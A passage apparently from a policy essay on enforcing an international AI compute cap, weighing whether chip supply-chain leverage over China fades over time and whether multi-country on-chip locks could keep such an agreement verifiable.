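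The strongest objection is that a violator can comply while its stockpile grows and its suppliers improve, then break the agreement when a cut-off would hurt least. In the example, once the state can make more than 600,000 H100-equivalents a year without foreign supplies, a cut-off can no longer push it below the cap, because it can replace its worn-out chips and add others however long the cut-off lasts. A compute limit might have to last for decades, and the dependencies would probably fade well before then.

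This objection seems right about a permanent agreement, but the leverage could still be useful in the first years. Governments could offer supplies in return for inspections and controls that would still work once China no longer needed the supplies. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest that all new AI chips could have locks that need regular approval from several countries. If a country left the agreement, the others could stop approving its chips, including those it had made itself.

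Such locks aren't ready. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. China could be making adequate immersion machines of its own by then, so other governments would have to get it to agree to the locks several years earlier, while it still needed their supplies.
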